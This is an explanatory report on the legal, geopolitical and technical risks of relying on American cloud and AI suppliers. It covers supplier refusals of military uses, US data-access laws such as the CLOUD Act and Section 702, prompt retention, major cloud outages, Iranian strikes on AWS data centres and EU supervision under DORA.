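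This case fits the D.C. Circuit's wide reading of supply-chain risk better than the narrow one, because Microsoft was able to deny a military customer its service and did so. The narrow meaning doesn't fit because Microsoft openly enforced published terms. The *Guardian* later reported that Israel had already guarded against this in its Nimbus contract, which forbids Google and Amazon to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. Google says its usual terms apply.

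### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic had long refused customers located in China. In September 2025 it extended the refusal to any company, wherever located, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve, such as Russia. A Singapore company 60% owned by a Chinese parent lost access even if all its staff and servers were in Singapore. As worded, the rule would also cover Volvo Cars in Sweden, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of its shares.

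Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries are, and that such companies could use Claude to help China's military or train competing models on Claude's answers. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

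Anthropic is a supplier that distrusts some of its customers, so "supply-chain risk" is the wrong name for its worry. But its reasoning is similar to the D.C. Circuit's. Anthropic excludes these companies for what they might do or be forced to do, not for anything they have done. European governments that worry about American clouds reason the same way about American law. The ownership threshold is also an imprecise test of control. A company with a 49% Chinese shareholder may be under firmer Chinese control than one with a passive 51% Chinese owner, though Anthropic's policy also mentions control more generally.

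### The supplier's veto

The case for letting suppliers refuse military uses they judge wrong can be put like this:

1. A supplier shares responsibility for uses of its product that it can foresee.
2. The law may permit a wrong use, or may not have caught up with a new technology.
3. A developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable.
4. The government can buy elsewhere, so a refusal does not stop it from acting.

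Anthropic relied on the second premise for surveillance and the third for weapons. The fourth is the most vulnerable, because only a few companies make frontier models. If all of them refused, unelected executives would be setting military policy. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and Ukraine had no comparable network. The Pentagon was in a much better position, since Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed contracts with it. A refusal also does less harm before a contract begins than in the middle of an operation.

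The opposing position is that elected governments must not depend on a supplier's veto:

1. Elected leaders, answerable to voters and courts, should decide how a country lawfully uses force.
2. A supplier that can limit or stop a military system takes over part of that decision.
3. Commanders can't plan around limits that they may discover only in use.
4. A government should therefore not rely on a supplier that keeps such a power.

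Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael testified that Anthropic had once suggested the Pentagon phone it in real time to ask for an exception to its rules. If that is true, the worry about commanders was reasonable, even though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract.

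But the argument justifies finding another supplier, not punishing the one that refused. Judge Lin made the same distinction, leaving the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers while striking down the wider measures. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the former officials add that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. The first premise also assumes that courts can check what the government does, which is difficult when a surveillance programme is secret.

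It can be true both that a company may refuse military work and that a government should arrange its systems to manage without that company. These positions conflict only when the company is irreplaceable, which is a reason for armed forces to prepare before a dispute begins.

### Air-gapped systems and allied forces

Many armed forces have prepared for such disputes by buying air-gapped American systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The supplier installs servers with their own control plane in the customer's building, and staff bring in models and updates through controlled transfers. The supplier then can't shut the system down or see its data remotely.

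Germany's armed forces ordered two air-gapped clouds from Google in 2025. Britain's defence ministry and a NATO training and analysis centre in Poland bought the same service that year. Australia had already commissioned a separate top-secret cloud from Amazon. France has gone further in replacing American suppliers. Its armed forces ministry has an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure, and in June 2026 France announced that its domestic intelligence service would drop Palantir for a French supplier.

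An air gap doesn't remove limits that a developer has trained into a model, and the customer still needs spare parts, security fixes and newer models. At the pace of AI development in 2026, a model that isn't replaced falls well behind newer ones within a year. Restricted networks can also make AI less useful. An American official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, lacked an API and agents.

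On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million. Its defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that no European supplier could offer the same abilities. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that nobody has independently checked Poland's claim to hold all the keys, and that local servers do not determine who writes and updates the software. If Washington barred Palantir from sending updates, Poland's copy might keep running, but Poland would have to maintain it without the company that built it.

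## Which governments can demand the data

If Poland does hold the keys to its Maven system, an American court could get little data from Palantir. The French hospital is more exposed, because Amazon runs the servers that process its patient summaries.

Putting all of those machines in Paris would settle the data's residency but not which states have jurisdiction, meaning legal power over a company or its property. France has jurisdiction over the building and the hospital, but the United States has jurisdiction over Amazon. An American judge can therefore order Amazon to fetch a file from Paris, much as a judge can order a bank to produce papers from a foreign branch.

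For several years it was unclear whether American warrants covered data stored abroad. In 2013 investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. The Supreme Court had heard the case but not yet ruled when Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

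### The CLOUD Act, step by step

The CLOUD Act extended an older law on stored communications to data held abroad, without creating a new kind of warrant. Federal, state and local investigators can use the older law, but only in criminal cases.

Investigators need a warrant to get the content of prompts and answers. A judge grants one on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. Account records, such as who pays for the account and when it was used, are easier to get. Some require only a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance.

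The US CLOUD Act's limit to serious crime applies to requests that foreign governments send to American providers under special agreements, not to American warrants. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, mistakenly applied that limit to American warrants when she told a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026 that the crime must be a serious one, such as terrorism (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She was right that the act gives nobody bulk access to customers' data.

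The provider must also have the data in its "possession, custody, or control". Control is the broadest of these terms. To decide whether a company has control, American courts ask whether it has the legal right to obtain the data, and some also ask whether it could do so in practice. A contract with Amazon's European subsidiary therefore doesn't protect the hospital's text from an American demand if the parent company can obtain it. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate, Richard (2025) reads the act as covering even non-American companies with American customers. An American court would first need jurisdiction over such a company, and is more likely to have it if the company does business in the United States.

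The act gives the provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order if two conditions hold: the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and disclosure could break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU opened talks on one in 2019 but had none by the end of 2025.

Without an agreement, Amazon would have to rely on comity, an older principle of respect between legal systems. The judge weighs how much the evidence matters, what penalties Amazon would face abroad, and whether investigators could get the data another way. The judge may still order disclosure, and may also forbid Amazon to tell the hospital.

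### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard two managers from Microsoft France. Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. Microsoft holds data under contracts with UGAP, which heise's *Not sovereign* describes as the central purchasing body for schools and town halls. Carniaux was asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data held under these contracts would never go to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. He answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

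ActuIA also quotes Carniaux as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". He added that Microsoft demands a precise justification for each request and tries to send the authorities to the customer instead. According to PPC Land, Lagarde said that since January 2025 Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data would not leave the EU. The two statements are compatible, since Lagarde was talking about where the data is stored and Carniaux about who can legally demand it. A truthful witness from Amazon or Google would have had to give the same answer as Carniaux.

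Carniaux told the senators that no European company had been affected by such requests in recent years. The National Assembly's inquiry, whose findings appear in *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (Chatelain, 2026), later obtained figures for the second half of 2025. Alliancy's *La commission d'enquête de l'Assemblée nationale réclame un « zéro Microsoft »* reports that Microsoft received 5,587 disclosure requests about customers worldwide and granted 75% of them. For two European companies, it handed over content under the CLOUD Act. Google received 60,000 requests and granted 89%.

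In May 2026 de Bilbao testified under oath that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. This is compatible with the newer figures, because the two companies were not public bodies and may not have been French. The 75% figure is harder to reconcile with de Bilbao's statement that Microsoft "systematically" contests requests, unless that means only that Microsoft reviews each one. Amazon, the hospital's actual host, stated in 2025 that since it began counting in 2020 it had not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States.

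Defenders of American clouds say disclosures are rare, and the figures for criminal warrants support this. Microsoft granted about 4,200 requests in six months but handed over content from only two European companies. An ordinary hospital therefore faces little risk from such warrants. But the average is a weaker guide to the risk for a ministry, an arms maker or an international court, which American officials have more reason to investigate. The counts also leave out most requests from intelligence agencies, because those are secret.

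### Section 702

Intelligence agencies have their own powers, the best known of which is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets them require American communications and cloud providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans believed to be abroad. Because the purpose is foreign intelligence, the agencies don't need to suspect a crime. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time but does not approve individual targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies identify them by details such as an email address or phone number.

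Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the same day as the order against Fable 5, but collection did not stop. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they run out. The court reportedly approved the programme for another year in March, so officials can compel providers' help until March 2027. Its ruling is still secret, and Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reports on a lawsuit to publish it. Providers can challenge an order before the court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

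The House of Representatives voted in April to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. In early December it was still unclear whether Congress would add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Much of the argument is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, a rule that would not protect non-Americans.

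If Congress lets the current Section 702 orders run out, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be an improvement for Europeans, but agencies could still collect data abroad by their own technical means under Executive Order 12333. Two Senate committee chairmen have also urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to make up for the loss of Section 702.

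In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must help. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that it now covers "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Amazon was already covered, so the change matters more for businesses with access to the equipment, possibly including an American company that rents a data centre to a cloud provider.

It is not publicly known whether agencies have used Section 702 to collect prompts sent to AI models. A personal chatbot account tied to an email address would fit their method of choosing targets much better than the hospital's software, which sends every patient's text through the same Amazon account.

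### What European law can block

Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, appears to rule out the CLOUD Act altogether. It says that a foreign order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. American investigators would then ask the French authorities to obtain the hospital's text under French law, which takes longer than serving a warrant on Amazon in the United States.

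But Article 48 does not bind an American judge. If Amazon received a warrant that bypassed the treaty, it might have to choose between contempt of court in the United States and a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The possible fine gives Amazon a reason to fight the warrant and the judge a reason to narrow it. The judge could still order disclosure, because the Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about a French law against disclosure, that such laws do not stop American courts from ordering it. Article 48 also allows transfers on other legal grounds, so disclosure would not always be illegal in Europe.

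The EU-US Data Privacy Framework allows European organisations to send personal data to certified American companies without extra safeguards. More than 3,700 organisations take part, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The framework rests on the European Commission's finding in July 2023 that the United States protects such data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. President Biden had issued an executive order to make that finding possible. The order limited intelligence collection and set up a review court for Europeans' complaints.

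The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. In the second case it found American surveillance disproportionate and Europeans' legal remedies inadequate. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who later chaired the National Assembly's inquiry, challenged the new framework. He argued that the review court is not independent and that agencies still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed and was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026.

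The framework now looks weaker than it did in 2023. The US government's promises rest on an executive order rather than a law (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*), so a president can withdraw them. The American board that oversees the safeguards lost its quorum in January 2025 after three of its five members were removed (Satish, 2026, *Third Time’s the Charm?*). The Supreme Court has since upheld President Trump's decision to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission enforces companies' promises under the framework.

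After that ruling, the EU's data-protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Officials on both sides told Duball's audience in November that the ruling changes nothing in practice, and a Commission official added that it concerns companies' conduct rather than government access. The distinction is fair, but the executive order and the oversight board remain weak points. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements, is preparing a new challenge.

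If the framework ended, the US government could still demand the same data. But if the hospital used a model with worldwide routing, it would need another legal basis for sending text to the United States. The usual alternative is standard contract clauses, which Satish describes as more costly and less flexible than the framework.

### Why prompts are harder to protect than files

The hospital can protect an archive by encrypting its records and keeping the keys in its own building, so that Amazon would have only unreadable files to hand over. According to Richard, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers encryption insufficient, notably because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too, but storing the keys on site avoids that problem.

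Customer-held keys do not solve the problem for ordinary inference, because Amazon's machine must decrypt the patient summary before Claude can process it. Confidential computing, which is meant to keep data unreadable to the machine's operator while the data is being processed, could reduce this exposure.

Prompts also combine sensitive material. To draft one letter, the hospital's software may draw a diagnosis, a list of drugs, test results and a family history from systems that normally keep them apart. Hosts keep logs of such prompts to detect misuse, and anyone who obtained those logs would have less work to do than someone who obtained the separate databases.

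| Service | Where the text may go | What the host or developer keeps | Who could receive a US order for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on Amazon Bedrock | EU only or worldwide, as the customer chooses | Nothing by default | AWS, but it should have no stored text |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, from Paris | Worldwide | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's own or rented infrastructure | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |

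An investigator who arrived a week after the hospital used Opus 5 should find nothing to collect, but with Fable 5.1 the whole month's letters could still be there. Investigators can also prevent records from being deleted while they seek a warrant. Under the law that the CLOUD Act amended, a written request, which no judge has to approve, obliges a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90.

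Civil courts can also order companies to keep data longer. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The order covered many users who had nothing to do with the dispute, but not business customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

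Zero retention protects strongly against demands for past text, but less against an order to start collecting new text. Section 702 lets agencies require a provider's help with future communications.

Routing can expose the data to demands from more governments. AWS's worldwide routing includes Mumbai, so the log of a Fable 5.1 request from Paris could be stored there. AWS would choose the location, and the hospital might not know it in advance. According to Richard's report, Indian law lets the state demand personal data without the person's consent for purposes such as security and public order. At the end of 2025, the European Commission had not recognised India's data protection as adequate.

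### European governments can demand data too

The EU has adopted a law similar to the American ones, which critics of the American laws sometimes overlook. Since August 2026, its e-Evidence regulation has allowed an authority in one member state to order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the provider stores them. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. De Bilbao cited the regulation in her testimony as a sign that democracies are converging.

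| | CLOUD Act warrant | Section 702 order | e-Evidence order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigation | Foreign intelligence | Criminal investigation |
| Judge's role, for content | Approves each warrant | Approves the programme yearly | Approves each order |
| Seriousness of the crime | No minimum | No crime needed | Usually a maximum sentence of at least three years |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Expired; existing orders run until March 2027 | In force |

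For criminal cases, de Bilbao's comparison is largely fair. Both laws apply to data held abroad, and both can put a provider in conflict with another country's rules. The European regulation has stricter limits, though. It normally requires authorities to approach the organisation responsible for the data, here the hospital, before its cloud provider, and it has special protections for professions bound by secrecy, such as doctors. US Justice Department policy since 2017 has also been to ask the customer first where possible, but a customer can't enforce that policy in court.

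The comparison does not cover surveillance by intelligence agencies. European states also spy, and French agencies can intercept communications with the prime minister's authorisation and without a judge's warrant. A French hospital is subject to French surveillance whichever cloud it uses, but using Amazon exposes it to American surveillance as well, over which French voters and courts have no power.

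A hospital can remove most of that extra exposure by choosing a host that has no American parent company and does no business in the United States. The EU's proposed assurance levels are meant to help customers find better-protected services. France's Health Data Hub, which makes national health records available for research, chose the French host Scaleway in 2026, according to an industry witness in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

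Even a French host may have to obey more than one government. In 2025 a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud, France's largest cloud company, to give Canadian police data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. The court had jurisdiction over OVHcloud because the company also does business in Canada. The case prompted a French member of parliament to submit a written question to the government, the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 11534*.

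## Outages, and data centres as targets in war

Most cloud outages result from faults such as a programming mistake, a broken cable or a failed cooling system, rather than from the actions of courts or governments. The French hospital can protect itself against many such faults by keeping a second AI service ready, but that doesn't help if the same fault stops both. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault stops several services because they all rely on the same component.

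AI services from competing developers can fail together because they rely on the same suppliers. ChatGPT and Claude may both run on machines rented from the same cloud provider, use the same company to protect their websites, or fetch a customer's emails through the same Microsoft software. Services can also fail together without a shared supplier. If ChatGPT goes down and its users all turn to Claude, the extra requests may overload Claude's machines.

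### Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025

At 8:48 a.m. Paris time on 20 October 2025, software in AWS's Northern Virginia region stopped being able to find DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services rely on. The fault was in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that keeps DynamoDB's addresses up to date:

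1. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, install the lists. Each copy runs in a different availability zone.
2. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but then ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it installed the list.
3. Meanwhile, a second enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
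4. The slow enactor overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the second enactor then deleted. That left DynamoDB's address record empty.

None of the enactors could repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Amazon runs three enactors so that one can fail safely, but this fault could happen only because several of them were working on the same record.

The engineers restored the record in just over two and a half hours, but most of the outage was still ahead. The system that manages the servers for EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, needs DynamoDB to keep track of them, and it had lost contact with many. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, and reconnecting them all took another three hours. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers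 couldn't reliably start new ones.

A backlog of network settings then caused the software that checks machines to classify some healthy ones as faulty and take them out of service. The outage ended at 11:20 p.m. Paris time, 14 and a half hours after it began.

The outage also affected customers outside Virginia. Redshift, Amazon's data-warehouse service, looked up some users' permissions in Virginia, so for an hour and a half those users couldn't run queries in any AWS region. Some customers couldn't sign in to the management console for other regions either. A fault in Virginia could therefore have caused trouble for a customer with all its data in Paris.

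AWS's account of the outage does not name any AI services. Converge Digest lists SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running AI models, among more than 75 affected services. The head of Perplexity, an AI search company, blamed AWS when the company's service went down that morning.

### Other shared components

Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disabled many of the machines behind Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic to Microsoft's services and to many of its customers. A safety check should have stopped the change but failed because of a bug. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, traffic then fell unevenly on the remaining machines, which slowed services in regions that the original fault had not affected. The outage lasted about eight hours and affected websites for Heathrow Airport and the bank NatWest.

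The outage of 18 November 2025 is a clearer example of a failure that affected AI. Many websites send their traffic through Cloudflare, an American company that speeds it up and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file it uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare sent the file to machines throughout its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that read it. For about three hours, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude, although the models run on other companies' machines. The hospital would probably have noticed nothing, because it sends its requests directly to Amazon.

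A much longer outage followed on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email service and the Microsoft 365 services that depend on it were down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists it first. The cause was a bug that Microsoft had introduced in July in the servers that pass traffic to its office services. *Microsoft explains global outage* (Mint, 2026) reports that Microsoft had tested the code mostly on older, less powerful machines, whereas the bug was worst on newer ones. The bug surfaced when a routine switch sent extra Teams traffic to the servers while 14% of them were out of service.

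As servers failed, Microsoft's software sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. A barrier meant to keep the problem within one group of servers also failed. At the peak, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. According to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services, and some hospitals cancelled operations. One consultancy put worldwide losses at about $7 billion, although such estimates are rough. Microsoft lost no email, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), and now plans to make its groups of servers smaller so that a fault affects fewer customers.

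OpenAI and Anthropic both reported trouble with their Microsoft connectors, the software that lets ChatGPT and Claude read a customer's emails and files. An office worker who wanted a summary of the day's email could have switched from one assistant to the other and had the same problem, even with both models working.

It is not always clear whether two services failed for the same reason. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, xAI's chatbot, went down within about half an hour of each other. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* gives separate causes for two of the outages: a routing error at OpenAI and a failure at SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several developers, blamed the tool's problems on Claude and Grok.

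Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX. If some of that capacity is in Memphis, a fault there could have affected both Claude and Grok. But this is speculation, and the companies have identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

### What a second supplier buys

Suppose the hospital has two AI providers, each of which is down 0.1% of the time, or 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. If their failures are fully independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is:

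0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 0.0001%

That is 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that both providers rely on a component that is down 0.05% of the time. Each provider is still down 0.1% of the time in total, so about half of its downtime comes from the shared component and half from faults of its own. The chance that both are down becomes:

0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

| What the hospital uses | Time with no service | Per year |
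|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.1% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Two independent providers | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| Two providers with the shared component | 0.05% | 4 hours 23 minutes |

The second supplier now only halves the downtime, whereas an independent one would have almost eliminated it. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would barely help, as with Anthropic's American hosts.

Even with independent suppliers, the hospital cannot limit downtime to 32 seconds a year, because it needs time to notice a fault and switch. If the first provider fails ten times a year and each switch takes five minutes, the hospital loses 50 minutes of service a year. It also has to test the switch regularly, since a backup that nobody has used for a year may not work.

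The percentages are invented, but there is some evidence on how often AI services fail separately. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which American users' complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times the normal number. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. Claude had 39 of them, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two, so Claude was the only one of the four over the threshold on at least 27 days. Complaints are a crude measure because they don't show how long a service was down. Still, a Claude customer with a second supplier would have been much better off that quarter.

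### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Calculations like these treat faults as accidents, but an attacker can hit several sites at once, including those meant to back each other up.

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

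AWS builds each region from at least three availability zones, which are separate enough that a fire or flood should affect only one. But according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can travel quickly between them, and drones can easily cover that distance.

According to AWS's status log (2026), the multi-zone design worked at first. On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power. Customers who ran their software in several zones were unaffected, and Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working. Others rushed to start machines in the two remaining zones, and some had to wait or choose a different type of machine.

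A second zone lost power about 17 hours later. S3 can survive the loss of one zone but not two, so many attempts to read or save data failed. Machines in the third zone kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones anywhere in the region. The management console and command-line tools were also failing when customers needed them to move their systems elsewhere. AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

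Kahn (2026) reports that Iranian strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE disrupted banking and payments. The strikes also affected ride-sharing and food-delivery services, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military was using an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its use of the model.

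In Bahrain, AWS urged customers to move out of the region after the first zone was damaged, and most did before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. MongoDB, whose database service runs partly on AWS, had expected customers with copies in other regions to notice little or nothing. But its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) offered no way to recover data stored only in Bahrain.

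In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but nobody confirmed this (Thubron, 2026, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). On 15 September, after months of trying, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. It said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones.

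A customer that followed Amazon's usual advice and spread its data over several zones in Bahrain could still have lost all of it, unless it also kept a copy outside the region.

### AI campuses in the Gulf

The strikes came while the UAE was building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover 26 square kilometres and draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt site that involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

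Six people familiar with the UAE's plans for an AI data centre campus told Reuters that the country was revising them after Iranian attacks (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase was likely to go ahead with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned but the details were under continuous review.

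Spreading out a campus makes it harder to destroy but less useful for training. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that chips training a large model together constantly exchange data, so moving them apart slows the work and raises the cost. Inference is affected much less, because each request can go to a single site. A dispersed network would therefore be more suitable for a country that mainly wants to use AI than for one that wants to train frontier models.

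A strike on an inference site would destroy computing power, which is harder to replace than the model's weights, since the developer has copies of those elsewhere. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and company in the country to the most advanced models. If they all came to rely on that site, a successful attack could leave them all looking for computing power abroad at the same time.

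### Ukraine's data left the country

Ukraine moved data to foreign clouds to protect it from war. Its law had kept government data out of the public cloud, but parliament changed this on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian officials copied tax, property and other records onto them. By the end of the year, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from the state, universities and companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems abroad in less than 45 days. Microsoft also helped ministries move their data to centres elsewhere in Europe. It reported that a Russian cruise missile had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre early in the war.

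Russian missiles can reach Frankfurt, but firing one at a data centre there would have meant attacking a NATO country, so distance was only part of the protection. The Gulf sites had no comparable protection. Iran was already firing at countries that hosted American forces, and it accused American technology companies of supporting military operations. American ownership gave Iran a reason to attack the Gulf sites, although it had helped Ukraine because the companies had safe sites to offer.

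The two cases complicate the argument for keeping data at home. A residency rule can keep records away from some foreign governments, but it may also leave the only copy within range of an enemy. For stored records, a country can reduce both risks by keeping an encrypted copy abroad and holding the keys itself. Estonia has gone further by keeping copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 treaty that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's.

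### Fewer failures, but larger ones

Large cloud providers can plausibly claim to fail less often than small ones because they have more engineers, spare machines and sites in other countries. The alternative can be much worse. In September 2025, a battery fire at the South Korean government's own data centre in Daejeon took 647 government systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that the government had not backed up elsewhere. A 2021 fire at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed some customers' only copies of their data.

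Providers define and report outages differently, so there are no good public figures for comparing large providers with small ones. Large providers still have ordinary faults. In October 2026 a damaged underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones. The backup arrangements also failed, and services that banks, courts and hospitals used were disrupted for about six hours, according to Haranas.

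Even if large providers are more reliable, a society may prefer several smaller ones. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different host that is down 0.2% of the time, and the failures are independent. Together they lose about 1,750 hours of service a year, but two hospitals are rarely down at once, and the others can help. If all 100 use one host that is down only 0.1% of the time, they lose half as many hours in total. But they are all down at the same time, for almost nine hours a year, and none can take over another's work.

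Each hospital, considered individually, is better off using the single host. But when many hospitals lose service at the same time, the harm falls on patients and the health service as a whole, so a hospital choosing its own supplier has little reason to take that harm into account. This is the main argument for having a public authority supervise such suppliers.

### Who supervises the suppliers

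Financial regulators have gone furthest in addressing the risks of relying on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave suppliers that support important functions. It also lets EU authorities directly supervise suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system.

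The authorities named the first 19 such suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, but not Cloudflare.

Supervisors can demand documents from these companies and inspect their sites. They can fine a company up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate, for up to six months. But they can only recommend changes to how a company runs its systems. If it ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service, though this is little threat to a supplier the banks can't replace.

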